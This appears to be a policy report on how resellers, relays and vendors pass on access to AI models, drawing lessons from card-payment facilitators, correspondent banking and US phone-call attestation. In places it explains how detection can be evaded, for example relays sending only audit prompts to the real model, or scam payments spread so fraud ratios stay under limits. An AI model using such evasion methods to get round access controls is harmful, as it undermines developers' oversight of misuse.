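| Malicious additions to code and setup instructions | None confirmed in 3,332 responses |
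| Obeying an instruction not to use tools | 4 services returned tool calls anyway in the first round, none in the second |
| Reported length of identical requests | 5 services reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API |

In the worst case, a service that sold Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% when the model was accessed through Anthropic. Cheap services did worse overall, but each group had only ten services, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

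A flag doesn't prove substitution, because extra instructions or different settings can also change a model's answers. An honest relay might also be flagged if a developer followed the advisory and weakened its answers to a suspicious account. A relay can also pass the test while substituting a cheaper model for some requests. In simulations in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests for GPT-6 Astra, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time, though it always raised one when Luna answered everything.

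For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while two services reported 4,416. The services may have added a long set of hidden instructions to the customer's question or reported a false number. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one service charged for such extra tokens. Customers who compared only the advertised price per token would have missed the extra charge.

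Neither sample represents the whole trade. Zhang and colleagues looked for services that researchers use. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excludes many of the sellers that Feldman and Qian describe. So the real rate of substitution among relays could be higher or lower.

Customers can test whether a relay has entirely replaced the advertised model with another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so a different pattern of choices suggests a different model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. But a relay that detects the test questions can send only those to the real model, and a harmless change of settings can also cause a false alarm.

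### Leaks from approved organisations

Most relays were never approved for anything, so the 80,000 servers are weak evidence of how often vetted companies leak. A relay's business depends on hiding its customers, while a security vendor in Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme has given its legal name, signed a contract and attached its reputation to the account. Nobody has published a count of leaks from approved partners.

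Vetted vendors can still create the same technical weakness as relays. If an honest vendor sends 500 customers' requests through one account without marking whose they are, the developer can't tell which customer sent which request. A relay might also want an approved account more than an ordinary one, because the developer's model will answer requests from it that would be refused on other accounts. A criminal would find it harder to use an accredited testing firm with past clients as a front than to pay a stranger to pass a face check, but could still bribe or deceive one of the firm's employees.

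People whom a developer excludes can also reach its models through an authorised product, without anyone reselling an account. Programmers in China could use Anthropic's and Google's models through Cursor until Cursor blocked their access, according to The Information. These were the ordinary models, as far as the reporting shows, and Cursor's permission to use them was never in doubt. Anthropic and Google depended on Cursor to enforce their regional limits.

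The clearest documented leak of a restricted model happened in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with that person's credentials and then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

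Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also describes the route as a contractor-linked system.

The case falls between diversion and theft. The contractor's employee had real credentials and seems to have let friends benefit from them. The employer presumably hadn't agreed to this. The case also differs from that of a vendor with customers, because the contractor worked for Anthropic and wasn't selling a product built on Mythos. Still, Anthropic had chosen to trust the contractor, and one employee was enough to extend access to people neither company had approved.

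David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the companies Anthropic had chosen could probably use the model. Even a small risk per person would therefore add up, as it did for the vendor with 5,000 customers. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

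The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. A person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg about the leak and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic's statement refers to a report rather than its own detection, which suggests that its monitoring may not have caught the group. People who wanted to use the model for attacks would have had strong reason to stay quiet, so a more dangerous leak could easily have lasted longer.

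## Relying on another firm's customer checks in payments and banking

Banks and card companies had customers they never met long before AI developers did. They accept another firm's check of a customer instead of doing their own, a practice called reliance. Reliance spares customers from showing the same documents twice and lets a bank serve people it could not afford to check itself. The bank still has to decide which firms to rely on, and someone has to pay when one of them gets a check wrong.

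The firm in the middle may be a company that signs up shops for card payments, a foreign bank, or a technology company that offers accounts through an app. All three arrangements have failed publicly at least once, and AI developers can learn as much from the failures as from the rules.

### How a small shop comes to accept cards

A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gave the buyer the card, and the acquirer collects the money for the shop. Visa and Mastercard run the networks that connect these banks, and they write the rules. Signing a contract directly with a market stall that makes a few hundred sales a month costs an acquirer too much, so many small sellers use a payment facilitator, such as Square or Stripe. The facilitator signs them up, passes on their payments and pays out the proceeds. The acquirer is in a similar position to an AI developer, the facilitator to a security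 vendor, and the shop to the vendor's customer.

The acquirer answers for what the shop does, even if the two never speak. In its June 2026 rulebook, Mastercard (2026) makes the acquirer responsible for "all acts and omissions" of the facilitator and its merchants. The acquirer may let the facilitator check that a shop is a genuine business, keep the records and watch for fraud, but the acquirer remains fully responsible if the facilitator fails at any of this. Visa (2024) also holds acquirers liable for their merchants and agents.

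An acquirer must register each facilitator with Mastercard and confirm every year that the facilitator is meeting its own duties. Mastercard can reject a facilitator or decline to renew it. Visa (2020) required acquirers to have at least $100 million in equity and to review a facilitator's risks and finances before registering it. Once a facilitator handled more than $50 million a year in Visa payments, its acquirer needed $500 million in equity or had to manage the payouts to merchants itself. Acquirers therefore had to be able to cover losses from a facilitator's mistakes, in addition to trying to prevent them.

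Until August 2026, Visa itself certified facilitators in CEMEA (Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa). It then ended that certification and left registration to the acquirers, so it now relies on them for this check.

Neither Mastercard nor Visa lets one payment facilitator serve another, so the chain between acquirer and shop can contain only one facilitator. Mastercard also requires every payment message to carry two numbers, one for the facilitator and one for the individual shop, so an acquirer can identify a shop's payments even if it has never met the shop.

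### Screening and the list of dropped merchants

Before a shop takes its first payment, Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the acquirer or payment facilitator to identify the business and its principal owners, verify the information they give, screen them against sanctions lists and confirm where the business operates. The acquirer or facilitator must also check that the shop's name doesn't imitate another company's and assign a code for its line of business. The code makes it easier to notice later if the shop's sales don't fit that line of business, as when a florist has the sales pattern of a casino.

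The acquirer must keep its evidence for two years after the merchant's contract ends. This can include photographs of the premises and supplier invoices showing that the merchant has goods to sell. Mastercard can audit these records. If an acquirer does not correct faults in its screening within 30 days, Mastercard can charge it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, to a maximum of $500,000 in a year.

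Acquirers also share MATCH Pro, a list of merchants they have dropped. An acquirer must search it for every prospective merchant, including the facilitator's, and a missed search can cost $5,000. Acquirers must also add any merchant they drop for a reason Mastercard specifies. Visa has its own terminated-merchant file. Such lists make it harder for a dishonest merchant to start again at another bank, though a new company with new owners on paper may still get through.

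The list can also hurt honest merchants, because all the other acquirers can see that one acquirer dropped a shop. Mastercard (2025) tells Californians who want to exercise their privacy rights over a record to contact the bank responsible for it. A merchant who thinks an entry is wrong may therefore have to persuade the same bank that dropped them.

### When a merchant outgrows its facilitator

A facilitator's customer can become too large for the acquirer to know only through the facilitator. Mastercard normally requires a merchant to sign a contract directly with an acquirer once its Mastercard and Maestro payments exceed $10 million a year. Digital Transactions reported an earlier increase in Mastercard's limit from $100,000 to $1 million, so the limit has risen a hundredfold in total. In 2020, Visa's limit was $1 million in the United States, Canada, Europe and some Asia-Pacific countries,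 and $100,000 elsewhere. Visa later exempted some low-risk categories and some merchants with a stable record at their facilitator, according to the consultancy post *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*.

Mastercard exempts hospitals, schools, utilities and tax payments from the $10 million limit. These involve large sums but are rarely faked to steal card payments. Other merchants can stay with the facilitator above $10 million only if the acquirer supervises the facilitator more closely. Mastercard must have reviewed how the acquirer uses facilitators, and the acquirer must have read-only access to the facilitator's systems and review at least 5% of the facilitator's newly signed merchants each month.

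A 5% sample is better for judging the facilitator than for catching bad merchants. Suppose a facilitator signs 400 merchants a month, four of them fraudulent, and the acquirer reviews 20 at random. Even if the reviewer recognises every fraud in the sample, the chance of finding at least one that month is only about 19%. Over a year at the same rates, the chance rises to about 92%. The reviews will have missed most of the fraudulent merchants by then, but the acquirer will probably know that the facilitator's checks are weak.

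### Counting fraud after approval

The networks don't expect screening to catch everyone, so they also measure results. In 2025, Visa merged five fraud and dispute programmes into one. Visa (2025) defines its central ratio, for payments where the card isn't physically present, as:

(fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

In most regions, Visa classed an acquirer as "above standard" at 0.5% across all its merchants and "excessive" at 0.7%. For a single merchant, the limit fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026. In most regions Visa ignores cases with fewer than 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, because a few disputes can push a small merchant over a percentage limit. The processor Checkout.com says in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* that Visa has since changed the calculation, raised the levels that trigger fees and reduced the fees.

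Mastercard tightened its rules on suspected scams in July 2026. Acquirers have 72 hours to investigate a merchant after a warning sign, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026). The payments company Solidgate says one such sign is a new merchant with at least 500 payments whose refunds and disputes together exceed 5% over 30 days. By the end of the 72 hours, the acquirer must either stop the merchant's payments or monitor the merchant. If it chooses monitoring, it must also record why it thinks the merchant is honest, as Checkout.com explains in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program*.

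### Merchants hidden behind other merchants

All these controls depend on each payment carrying the number of the shop that made the sale. In transaction laundering, a merchant with an account processes payments for another merchant that has no contract with the acquirer or facilitator, so those payments carry the wrong number. This is the payment industry's version of the relay, and pooling helps the hidden merchant in much the same way.

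Suppose a scam takes 20,000 card payments a month and its victims dispute 10% of them. Those 2,000 disputes would put it far over Visa's April 2026 limit for a merchant. Suppose the scammer instead spreads the payments over ten furniture shops, each with 48,000 honest payments and 100 disputes on them. Each shop now has 300 disputes in 50,000 payments, or 0.6%, and none reaches the limit. If these shops were the acquirer's only merchants, the acquirer's ratio would also be 0.6%, above its own limit of 0.5%, and it would have to look for the cause. In a portfolio ten times larger, with the other merchants as honest as the furniture shops, the ratio would fall to about 0.25%, below the acquirer's limit, and the scam would again be hidden.

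In 2020 First Data, one of the largest American payment processors, agreed to pay $40.2 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). First Data used outside sales companies to recruit merchants. According to the FTC, one of them, First Pay Solutions, laundered card payments for scams, and First Data ignored repeated warnings about it from its own employees and from banks. First Pay's owner agreed to pay about $270,000. First Data's settlement was about 150 times as large, partly because it had far more money and could have ended the arrangement.

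In the First Data case the intermediary disguised the merchants, but an intermediary can also hide merchants by acting as the seller itself. Paddle, a British company, sells software for other firms as the "merchant of record", so it appears as the seller on the buyer's card statement. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had given deceptive overseas tech-support sellers access to the US card system through its own merchant accounts, and to stop processing payments for tech-support telemarketers. Acting as merchant of record is an ordinary, legal business, but it means that everyone upstream sees only one respectable company. An AI developer has the same limited view when a vendor sends all its customers' requests through one account.

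### Accounts that another bank's customers use

Suppose an importer in Accra has to pay a supplier in dollars. The importer's bank in Ghana has no branch in the United States, so it sends the payment through a dollar account it keeps at a bank in New York. This arrangement is called correspondent banking. Under the definition used by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the New York bank is the correspondent and the Ghanaian bank is the respondent. The New York bank has vetted the Ghanaian bank but not the importer.

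Two variations make the account riskier. If the Ghanaian bank lets a smaller bank in Togo send payments through the account, the account is "nested", and the customer behind a payment may be two banks away from the New York bank. If the Ghanaian bank's customers can use the New York account directly, for example by writing cheques on it, it is a payable-through account.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the anti-money-laundering standards that most countries put into law. Its Recommendation 13 covers banks (correspondents) that provide services to other banks (respondents). The correspondent must learn what business the respondent does, how well its country supervises it and whether it has faced investigation or regulatory action over money laundering. It must also assess the respondent's controls, establish each bank's responsibilities and get senior management to approve the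 relationship. CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, reprints the rule that correspondents may not serve shell banks, which have no physical presence, and must satisfy themselves that their respondents don't let shell banks use the account either.

None of this generally requires the New York bank to check the importer. FATF said so in 2016 guidance, because banks had begun to close correspondent accounts partly out of fear that regulators expected them to know their customers' customers. The importer has no contract with the New York bank and has already shown its papers to a bank in Accra, whose staff speak its language and can visit its warehouse. A second check from New York would cost a lot and probably find less. The correspondent must still monitor the payments it carries. If one looks odd, it can ask the respondent about that payment and the person behind it.

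For payable-through accounts, FATF also requires the correspondent to be satisfied that the respondent has checked every customer with direct access to the account and can provide the information on request. This extra duty depends on how much control the customer has. Anthropic is similarly stricter with products whose customers can direct the model than with managed services.

In the United States, section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 requires banks to apply risk-based checks to the correspondent accounts they keep for foreign banks. The checks must go further if the foreign bank has an offshore licence or comes from a country that the authorities have singled out for weak controls. The US bank must then find out whether other foreign banks use the account and take reasonable steps to assess the risks they bring. If the foreign bank's shares don't trade publicly, the US bank must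 also identify its owners.

All of this depends on the respondent telling the truth. Danske Bank of Denmark pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. Its Estonian branch had served high-risk customers from outside Estonia, including many from Russia, and moved about $160 billion for them through American banks. When those banks asked about the branch's customers and controls, Danske misled them, even though it was a large, licensed bank supervised by national regulators. An AI developer that asks a vendor how it checks its customers has less outside assurance that the answers are true.

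### Who answers for a borrowed check

Under FATF's Recommendation 17, a bank may rely on another firm to identify a customer, identify the customer's real owners and establish what the customer wants the account for. It can't hand over the continuing duty to monitor the account. CFATF's *Recommendation 17* requires the relying bank to obtain the necessary information immediately and to make sure it can get copies of the documents. The other firm must be supervised and have proper procedures for checking customers. The bank keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the checks even when it meets all these conditions.

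Leaving responsibility with the bank that relies on another firm's customer check gives the bank a reason to ask how good the check was. If responsibility moved to the checker, a bank would do best to rely on whichever firm approved the most customers, and the weakest checker would get the most business. Leaving it with the bank can punish a careful bank for another firm's mistake, but the bank chose whose check to accept and earns money from the customer.

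The United States makes a limited exception for a bank that relies on another regulated financial institution to verify a customer's identity. Regulators won't hold the bank responsible for the other institution's failure if the reliance was reasonable and the other institution certifies its programme every year. This seems a sensible compromise when an examiner also visits the institution that did the check, because otherwise the bank's own liability is the only safeguard on the check's quality.

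FATF also distinguishes reliance from outsourcing. A firm that does the checks as a bank's agent, under the bank's procedures, isn't a third party in FATF's sense, and the bank is responsible for the checks as if its own staff had done them. A payment facilitator is closer to an agent, because under Mastercard's rules it signs each shop "as an agent of the Acquirer". A security vendor that checks customers by its own standards, for its own reasons, is closer to a third party. A developer could turn the vendor into something like an agent by writing the standards for those checks.

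### When only the intermediary has the records

Synapse, a San Francisco company, connected banks to technology companies that offered accounts through apps. When a saver opened an account in an app such as Yotta, the money went to a partner bank such as Evolve Bank & Trust. The bank often held it in a pooled account "for the benefit of" many savers. The bank knew the pool's total, and Synapse's ledger recorded each saver's share.

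Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May the partner banks lost access to its systems, and more than 100,000 people were locked out of about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than they owed according to Synapse's ledger. The banks disagreed with the ledger and with one another about where the money had gone. Deposit insurance didn't help because it covers bank failures, and no bank had failed.

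In a sense every saver had passed a check, but the banks had no reliable way to match savers to balances without the intermediary. They also had not reconciled the pool with the ledger well enough to notice that the two no longer matched. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks keep direct and continuous access to records of each saver's balance, even if the intermediary goes out of business, and reconcile them every day.

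A vendor that identifies its customers to the developer only by number creates the same dependence. If the developer finds that customer 4471 has been writing ransomware, only the vendor's database shows which company that is. The vendor might lose the database or go bankrupt, or an employee might change the entry. People quickly notice missing money, which is what Synapse's records tracked, but a wrong entry in a list of AI customers could go unnoticed until someone needed it.

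A developer could avoid this without learning every customer's name if the vendor deposited an encrypted copy of its customer list with an outside custodian, who would release an entry only after a report of serious misuse. The developer would also want to test a few entries each month, since the list can be wrong.

### When banks drop whole classes of customer

Making a bank answer for its customers' customers harms some honest people. Suppose an acquirer earns $300 a year from each small online pharmacy, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $500,000 in fines and losses. The expected loss is $500, so the acquirer loses $200 a year on the average pharmacy. It does best to drop them all, including the 999 in 1,000 that would have caused no trouble that year.

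The result changes if the acquirer can cheaply tell good pharmacies from bad ones. A check that costs $100 and removes 90% of the risk leaves an expected loss of $50, and the acquirer makes $150 a year on each pharmacy. So strict liability, which makes the firm pay however careful it was, drives out a class of customers mainly when no affordable check separates good from bad. A rule that punished only careless acquirers would keep more pharmacies in business, but acquirers would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

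Banks call this kind of withdrawal de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many British money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Researchers at the BIS found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Liability was not the only cause. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor, and that compliance costs helped make small accounts unprofitable. Anti-money-laundering law punishes a bank for inadequate controls, not for every bad payment. But a bank that can't predict what an examiner will call inadequate may behave as if it were liable for every bad payment.

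Regulators can also intervene when a company excludes customers. PYMNTS reported that in March 2026 the FTC warned four payment companies not to deny service over customers' political or religious beliefs.

Model access probably has customers in a similar position to the online pharmacies. If a developer removed vendors from its programme after a single customer's misuse, vendors would have good reason to refuse new testing firms, freelance researchers and customers in countries they don't know well. These include many of the defenders that developers' partner programmes are meant to reach.

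### What carries over to model access

Most of the networks' rules have a possible counterpart in AI, though developers have adopted few of them so far.

| Rule in card payments | Nearest counterpart in model access |
|---|---|
| The acquirer registers each facilitator | The developer approves a partner, product or managed service |
| Every payment carries the merchant's number | A code for each end user, if the intermediary sends one |
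| A facilitator can't serve another facilitator | Approval to serve customers, with no published limit on further links |
| Large merchants need a direct contract | Direct vetting of end users, as on Cursor |
| Some acquirers review 5% of new merchants | None in the developers' published programme rules |
| Acquirers share a list of dropped merchants | None in the developers' published programme rules |
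| Visa limits the rate of fraud and disputes | None, because nobody has a reliable count of misuse |

The networks' rules work because payments leave a uniform record, with every acquirer using the same fields for the merchant, its line of business and the amount. AI developers could agree on something similar, and a vendor could easily add a customer number to each request. Telephone companies go further and sign a statement about where a call came from. A prompt reveals more about what a customer is doing than a payment record such as "$49.99, software" does. But a cloud platform or a zero data retention agreement may keep the prompt from the developer, while the network always receives the payment amount.

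The missing count of misuse is harder to fix. When a shop cheats someone, the victim sees the charge and complains to a bank that belongs to the same network. The complaint goes back down the chain with the merchant's number on it. If an attacker encrypts a hospital's files, the hospital doesn't know which model, if any, helped write the code, and it has no account through which to file a dispute. Developers therefore can't calculate anything like Visa's ratio for a vendor. They can count blocked requests and suspicious sessions, but those figures cover only what their own filters noticed.

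Reversing and pricing losses carries over least well to AI. When a buyer disputes a card payment, the refund comes from the shop, or from the facilitator or acquirer if the shop has disappeared. The card networks can therefore tolerate some fraud and charge for the risk. From mid-2026, Mastercard charges fees for merchants in its specialty categories, which include gambling and adult content (Mastercard, 2026). The fees are $1,000 a year for each registration, two cents per payment and 0.1% of sales, plus $50,000 a year from the acquirer. For a merchant with 40,000 payments of $50, the first three fees total $3,800, or 0.19% of its $2 million in sales.

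A developer could charge vendors in a similar way, and the fees might pay for better checks. But the fees wouldn't undo an exploit after someone had used it, and the worst case could cost far more than all the fees together. Visa's April 2026 limit let a merchant have nearly 1.5 fraud reports or disputes per 100 payments, while in the example of the invented vendor with 5,000 customers, serious misuse by even one customer in 1,000 was too much. Developers therefore have more reason than card networks to limit what a customer can do before anything goes wrong. Payment-style penalties suit smaller, recoverable losses, such as unpaid bills or a vendor's breach of its resale terms.

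Regulators also enforce the rules in finance. Examiners can visit an acquirer or a correspondent bank and read its files, and FATF's Recommendation 17 lets banks rely on another firm's customer checks only if that firm is supervised. No comparable authority examines how security vendors check their customers, so a strict reading of the recommendation would rule out relying on a vendor's checks.

Card networks enforce much of their system by contract. Mastercard can conduct audits, charge for poor screening and remove a facilitator because banks agree to those terms when they join the network. AI developers have the same kind of leverage over vendors that need their models, and could write the same audit rights into their terms. How developers and vendors divide losses is a separate contractual question.

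AI developers have less leverage than card networks in one respect. An acquirer that loses access to Visa or Mastercard can't easily replace it, and a merchant that one acquirer drops goes on a list that other acquirers must search. A vendor that Anthropic removes could apply to OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI might have no way to learn about the removal.

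## Vouching for other people's traffic in telephone networks

American phone companies attach an attestation to a call, which is a signed statement of what the company that sent the call has checked about its origin. With a card payment, by contrast, the acquirer can't tell from the merchant's number how well anyone checked the merchant. Other phone companies can use the attestation even if they have never dealt with the caller. AI intermediaries could attach similar statements to their requests, and phone companies have more than five years of experience with what happens to such statements in practice.

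### How a phone company signs a call

A ringing phone displays whatever number the caller's side sent, so a swindler can make a call appear to come from a bank. Phone companies call this spoofing. It can be legitimate, for example when a business displays its main number on calls from other lines. Since June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has required most phone companies to sign calls under a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the steps:

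1. The originating provider, the company that puts the call on the public network, considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It writes the number, its own name and an attestation level (A, B or C) into a short record, signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Each company that carries the call passes the record on.
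4. The terminating provider, which serves the person receiving the call, checks the signature with a matching public key. It can then use the level, along with other evidence, to decide whether to deliver the call, mark it as probable spam or block it.

A valid signature proves which company signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true. Passing on the original record also avoids the double counting that Jøsang warned about, because a company in the middle adds no recommendation of its own.

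Each level has an exact meaning:

| Level | Did the signer put the call on the network? | Can it identify its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to use the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ("full") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B ("partial") | Yes | Yes | No |
| C ("gateway") | Not necessarily | No | No |

Companies use level C for any call that doesn't qualify for A or B, such as one they bring in from abroad.

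Level A is therefore a claim about a phone number. Suppose a man rents a number under his real name and uses it to sell fake health insurance. His phone company knows who he is and gave him the number, so level A is correct. Level A still has some use, because the police can find him and other companies can block the number. But it doesn't mean that the phone company has checked whether he is honest.

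The "customer" in these definitions may also be someone other than the caller. In its rules on who may sign calls, the FCC quotes an industry definition under which the customer "may or may not be the ultimate end-user". When a call comes through a reseller, the originating provider usually identifies only the reseller. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap", and AI developers have the same gap when a vendor sends them its customers' requests.

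### The calls that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters in the state received 9,581 calls in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The message told them to save their votes for November and said that voting that Tuesday would only help Republicans. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was responsible. According to a commissioner's statement from the FCC (2024), he made the recording with help from an acquaintance, using publicly available software and $150.

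The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden in the same primary and had nothing to do with the message. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces how the calls reached voters. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corp. Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them on the public phone network and signed all of them at level A.

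In February, Lingo told the FCC that the switch routing Life's calls had signed them at level A "inadvertently". In March, it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and had a "verified association" with the numbers they used. Lingo had signed all of Life's calls at level A based on that form.

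The FCC rejected this, finding that a phone company can't use a blanket tick-box form to hand its whole duty to verify over to the customer. Lingo had no evidence connecting Life with the number, and it apparently didn't routinely check whether the form was reliable. Christianson's warning about private meanings applies here, because "verified" meant between Lingo and Life that Life had ticked a box, but the companies further along received only the letter A and had no way to know this.

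The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), Lingo also agreed to use level A only for numbers that it had given to the caller itself, and to verify each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. The other main pressure on Lingo came from its peers, because in February the FCC had told all American phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if it didn't deal with illegal calls within 48 hours.

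Honest signing alone wouldn't have stopped Kramer. Lingo knew who Life was but not whether it had the right to use the number, so the correct level was probably B. That would have given terminating providers more reason to be suspicious, but many of the calls might still have gone through. If Kramer had displayed a number he had the right to use, Lingo could have had good grounds for level A, and voters could have heard the same false message.

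### Knowing the company that hands over the call

Besides signing calls, each phone company must file a statement in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database describing how it prevents illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls only from providers with a filing there, so removal from the database cuts a company off from the American phone network. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies, and in April 2026 it counted 10,872 with filings.

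A filing doesn't prove that a company is trustworthy. The FCC is looking into whether some companies create dummy filings so illegal callers can start up quickly. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* mentions filings made under stolen company identities.

The FCC also requires a phone company to know its upstream provider, the company that hands it calls directly. It must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that this provider isn't using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. As in correspondent banking, the company generally doesn't have to investigate that provider's own customers. Each link in the chain should therefore be checked by a company close to it.

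This division of labour makes sense because there are far fewer phone companies than callers. The United States had about 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, or roughly 43,000 for each company in the database. An AI developer could likewise examine a few dozen vendors much more thoroughly than it could examine all their customers.

But the company doing the checking usually earns money from the calls. The company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, so the worst carriers shouldn't be hard to find. Consumer advocates described how other phone companies kept carrying scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco even after repeated investigations led back to it.

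Those investigations are called tracebacks. The Industry Traceback Group, part of the trade association USTelecom, asks the terminating provider which company sent it a suspicious call. It then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the originating provider and, if possible, the caller. According to the FCC (2025), the group traced 3,606 calls in 2024 and identified 714 providers, 275 of them for the first time. The average trace took 4.9 steps, down from 5.9 the year before. Seventy-seven providers didn't respond. Providers warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed traces, compared with 84% in 2023.

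The FCC at first required only gateway providers, which bring in calls from abroad, to answer trace requests within 24 hours. It later extended the deadline to other phone companies. If every company took the full day, an average trace would take about five working days. A caller can do a lot of damage in that time, but a court case would take much longer.

Tracing helps only if someone acts on the result. According to Commsrisk, the FCC referred only one robocall crime to federal prosecutors in 2024.

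### Did signing reduce unwanted calls?

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software. Only 54.8% of the calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had ever recorded. Older equipment is one reason the share isn't higher, because connections that don't use internet technology can't carry a signature. TNS (2025), another supplier to the industry, found that 84% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

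TransNexus also measured how many calls at each level were robocalls, meaning automated calls:

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A call at level C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call at level A, so the levels are useful for identifying robocalls. But level A calls were so common that they accounted for about 39% of the robocalls at these three levels. A phone company that trusted every level A call would let all of those through.

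The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls used level A for 71% of the calls they signed. Level A therefore means much less from some companies than from others, and a terminating provider can judge a call better by considering the signer as well as the level. One of the standard's aims is to let phone companies do this by judging a signer's reputation over time.

Many level A signatures are false. Transaction Network Services (TNS) told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, smaller carriers had put level A on 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, and some of the top carriers had put it on about 8% of theirs. Nobody can have a right to use an invalid number, so these signatures can't be right. The American Bankers Association and other groups studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, shops and healthcare companies, and more than half arrived at level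 A or B. Any level B signatures among them weren't necessarily false, because a company that signs at level B doesn't claim to have verified the number.

Spoofed numbers signed at level A are rare in tracebacks, however. In 2025 the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of traces, but only about 75 traces involved a spoofed number at level A, or roughly 2% if the group made about as many traces as in 2024. This may be because many illegal callers now rent real numbers and get level A honestly, like the man with the fake health insurance. But the group doesn't trace a random sample of calls, so its figures don't show how common false signatures are.

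About 45 traces led to spoofed calls that came from a hacked calling platform and were signed at level A. In roughly 1,000 other traces, a company later in the call's path had signed at level A or B, which only the originating provider is supposed to use.

The total number of robocalls has hardly changed. Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by YouMail, which makes a robocall-blocking app, of 52.8 billion calls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. This doesn't prove that signing failed, because many robocalls are lawful, such as appointment reminders, and there might have been more illegal ones without signing. But these totals provide little evidence that signing by itself has greatly reduced the number of robocalls Americans receive.

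### The FCC's changes in 2025 and 2026

Under tightened FCC rules, a phone company may hire another firm to do the technical work of signing, but the phone company must choose the level itself and use its own certificate, the digital credential that identifies the signer. The FCC (2025) required compliance by 18 September 2025.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed going further by letting a company use level A only if it had issued the number itself or had seen a "delegate certificate" from the company that did. This is close to Hardy's answer to the confused deputy, because the caller's side would have to prove its right to that particular number. The FCC also proposed that the company serving the caller directly should choose the level, even if it is a reseller with no network of its own. That company is the most likely to know which level is correct.

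The same proposal would spell out how to check an upstream provider. A phone company would have to:

- collect the names of anyone who owns 10% or more of the provider, and ask whether another company has cut it off
- speak to one of its owners or leaders
- confirm that its address is a real place of business
- look for warning signs such as stock photos of supposed staff
- keep watching its traffic, and stop serving it if the evidence shows that it is probably sending illegal calls

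The FCC would protect companies from liability under its rules when they reasonably decide to drop a provider. It would also end the "high volume" condition, so companies would have to act to prevent any illegal calls.

The FCC also wants more from the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that sets the conditions for signing. STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) cites the industry's ability to react quickly as one reason for letting it run the system. STI-GA removed many signers in 2025, but on FCC orders. It told FCC staff that it had permanently removed companies on its own initiative only for failing to pay fees or supply revenue data, and that companies accused of false signing had corrected the problem. The FCC suspects that STI-GA has been too forgiving, and has proposed that it vet signers before admitting them and get regular information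 from the traceback group.

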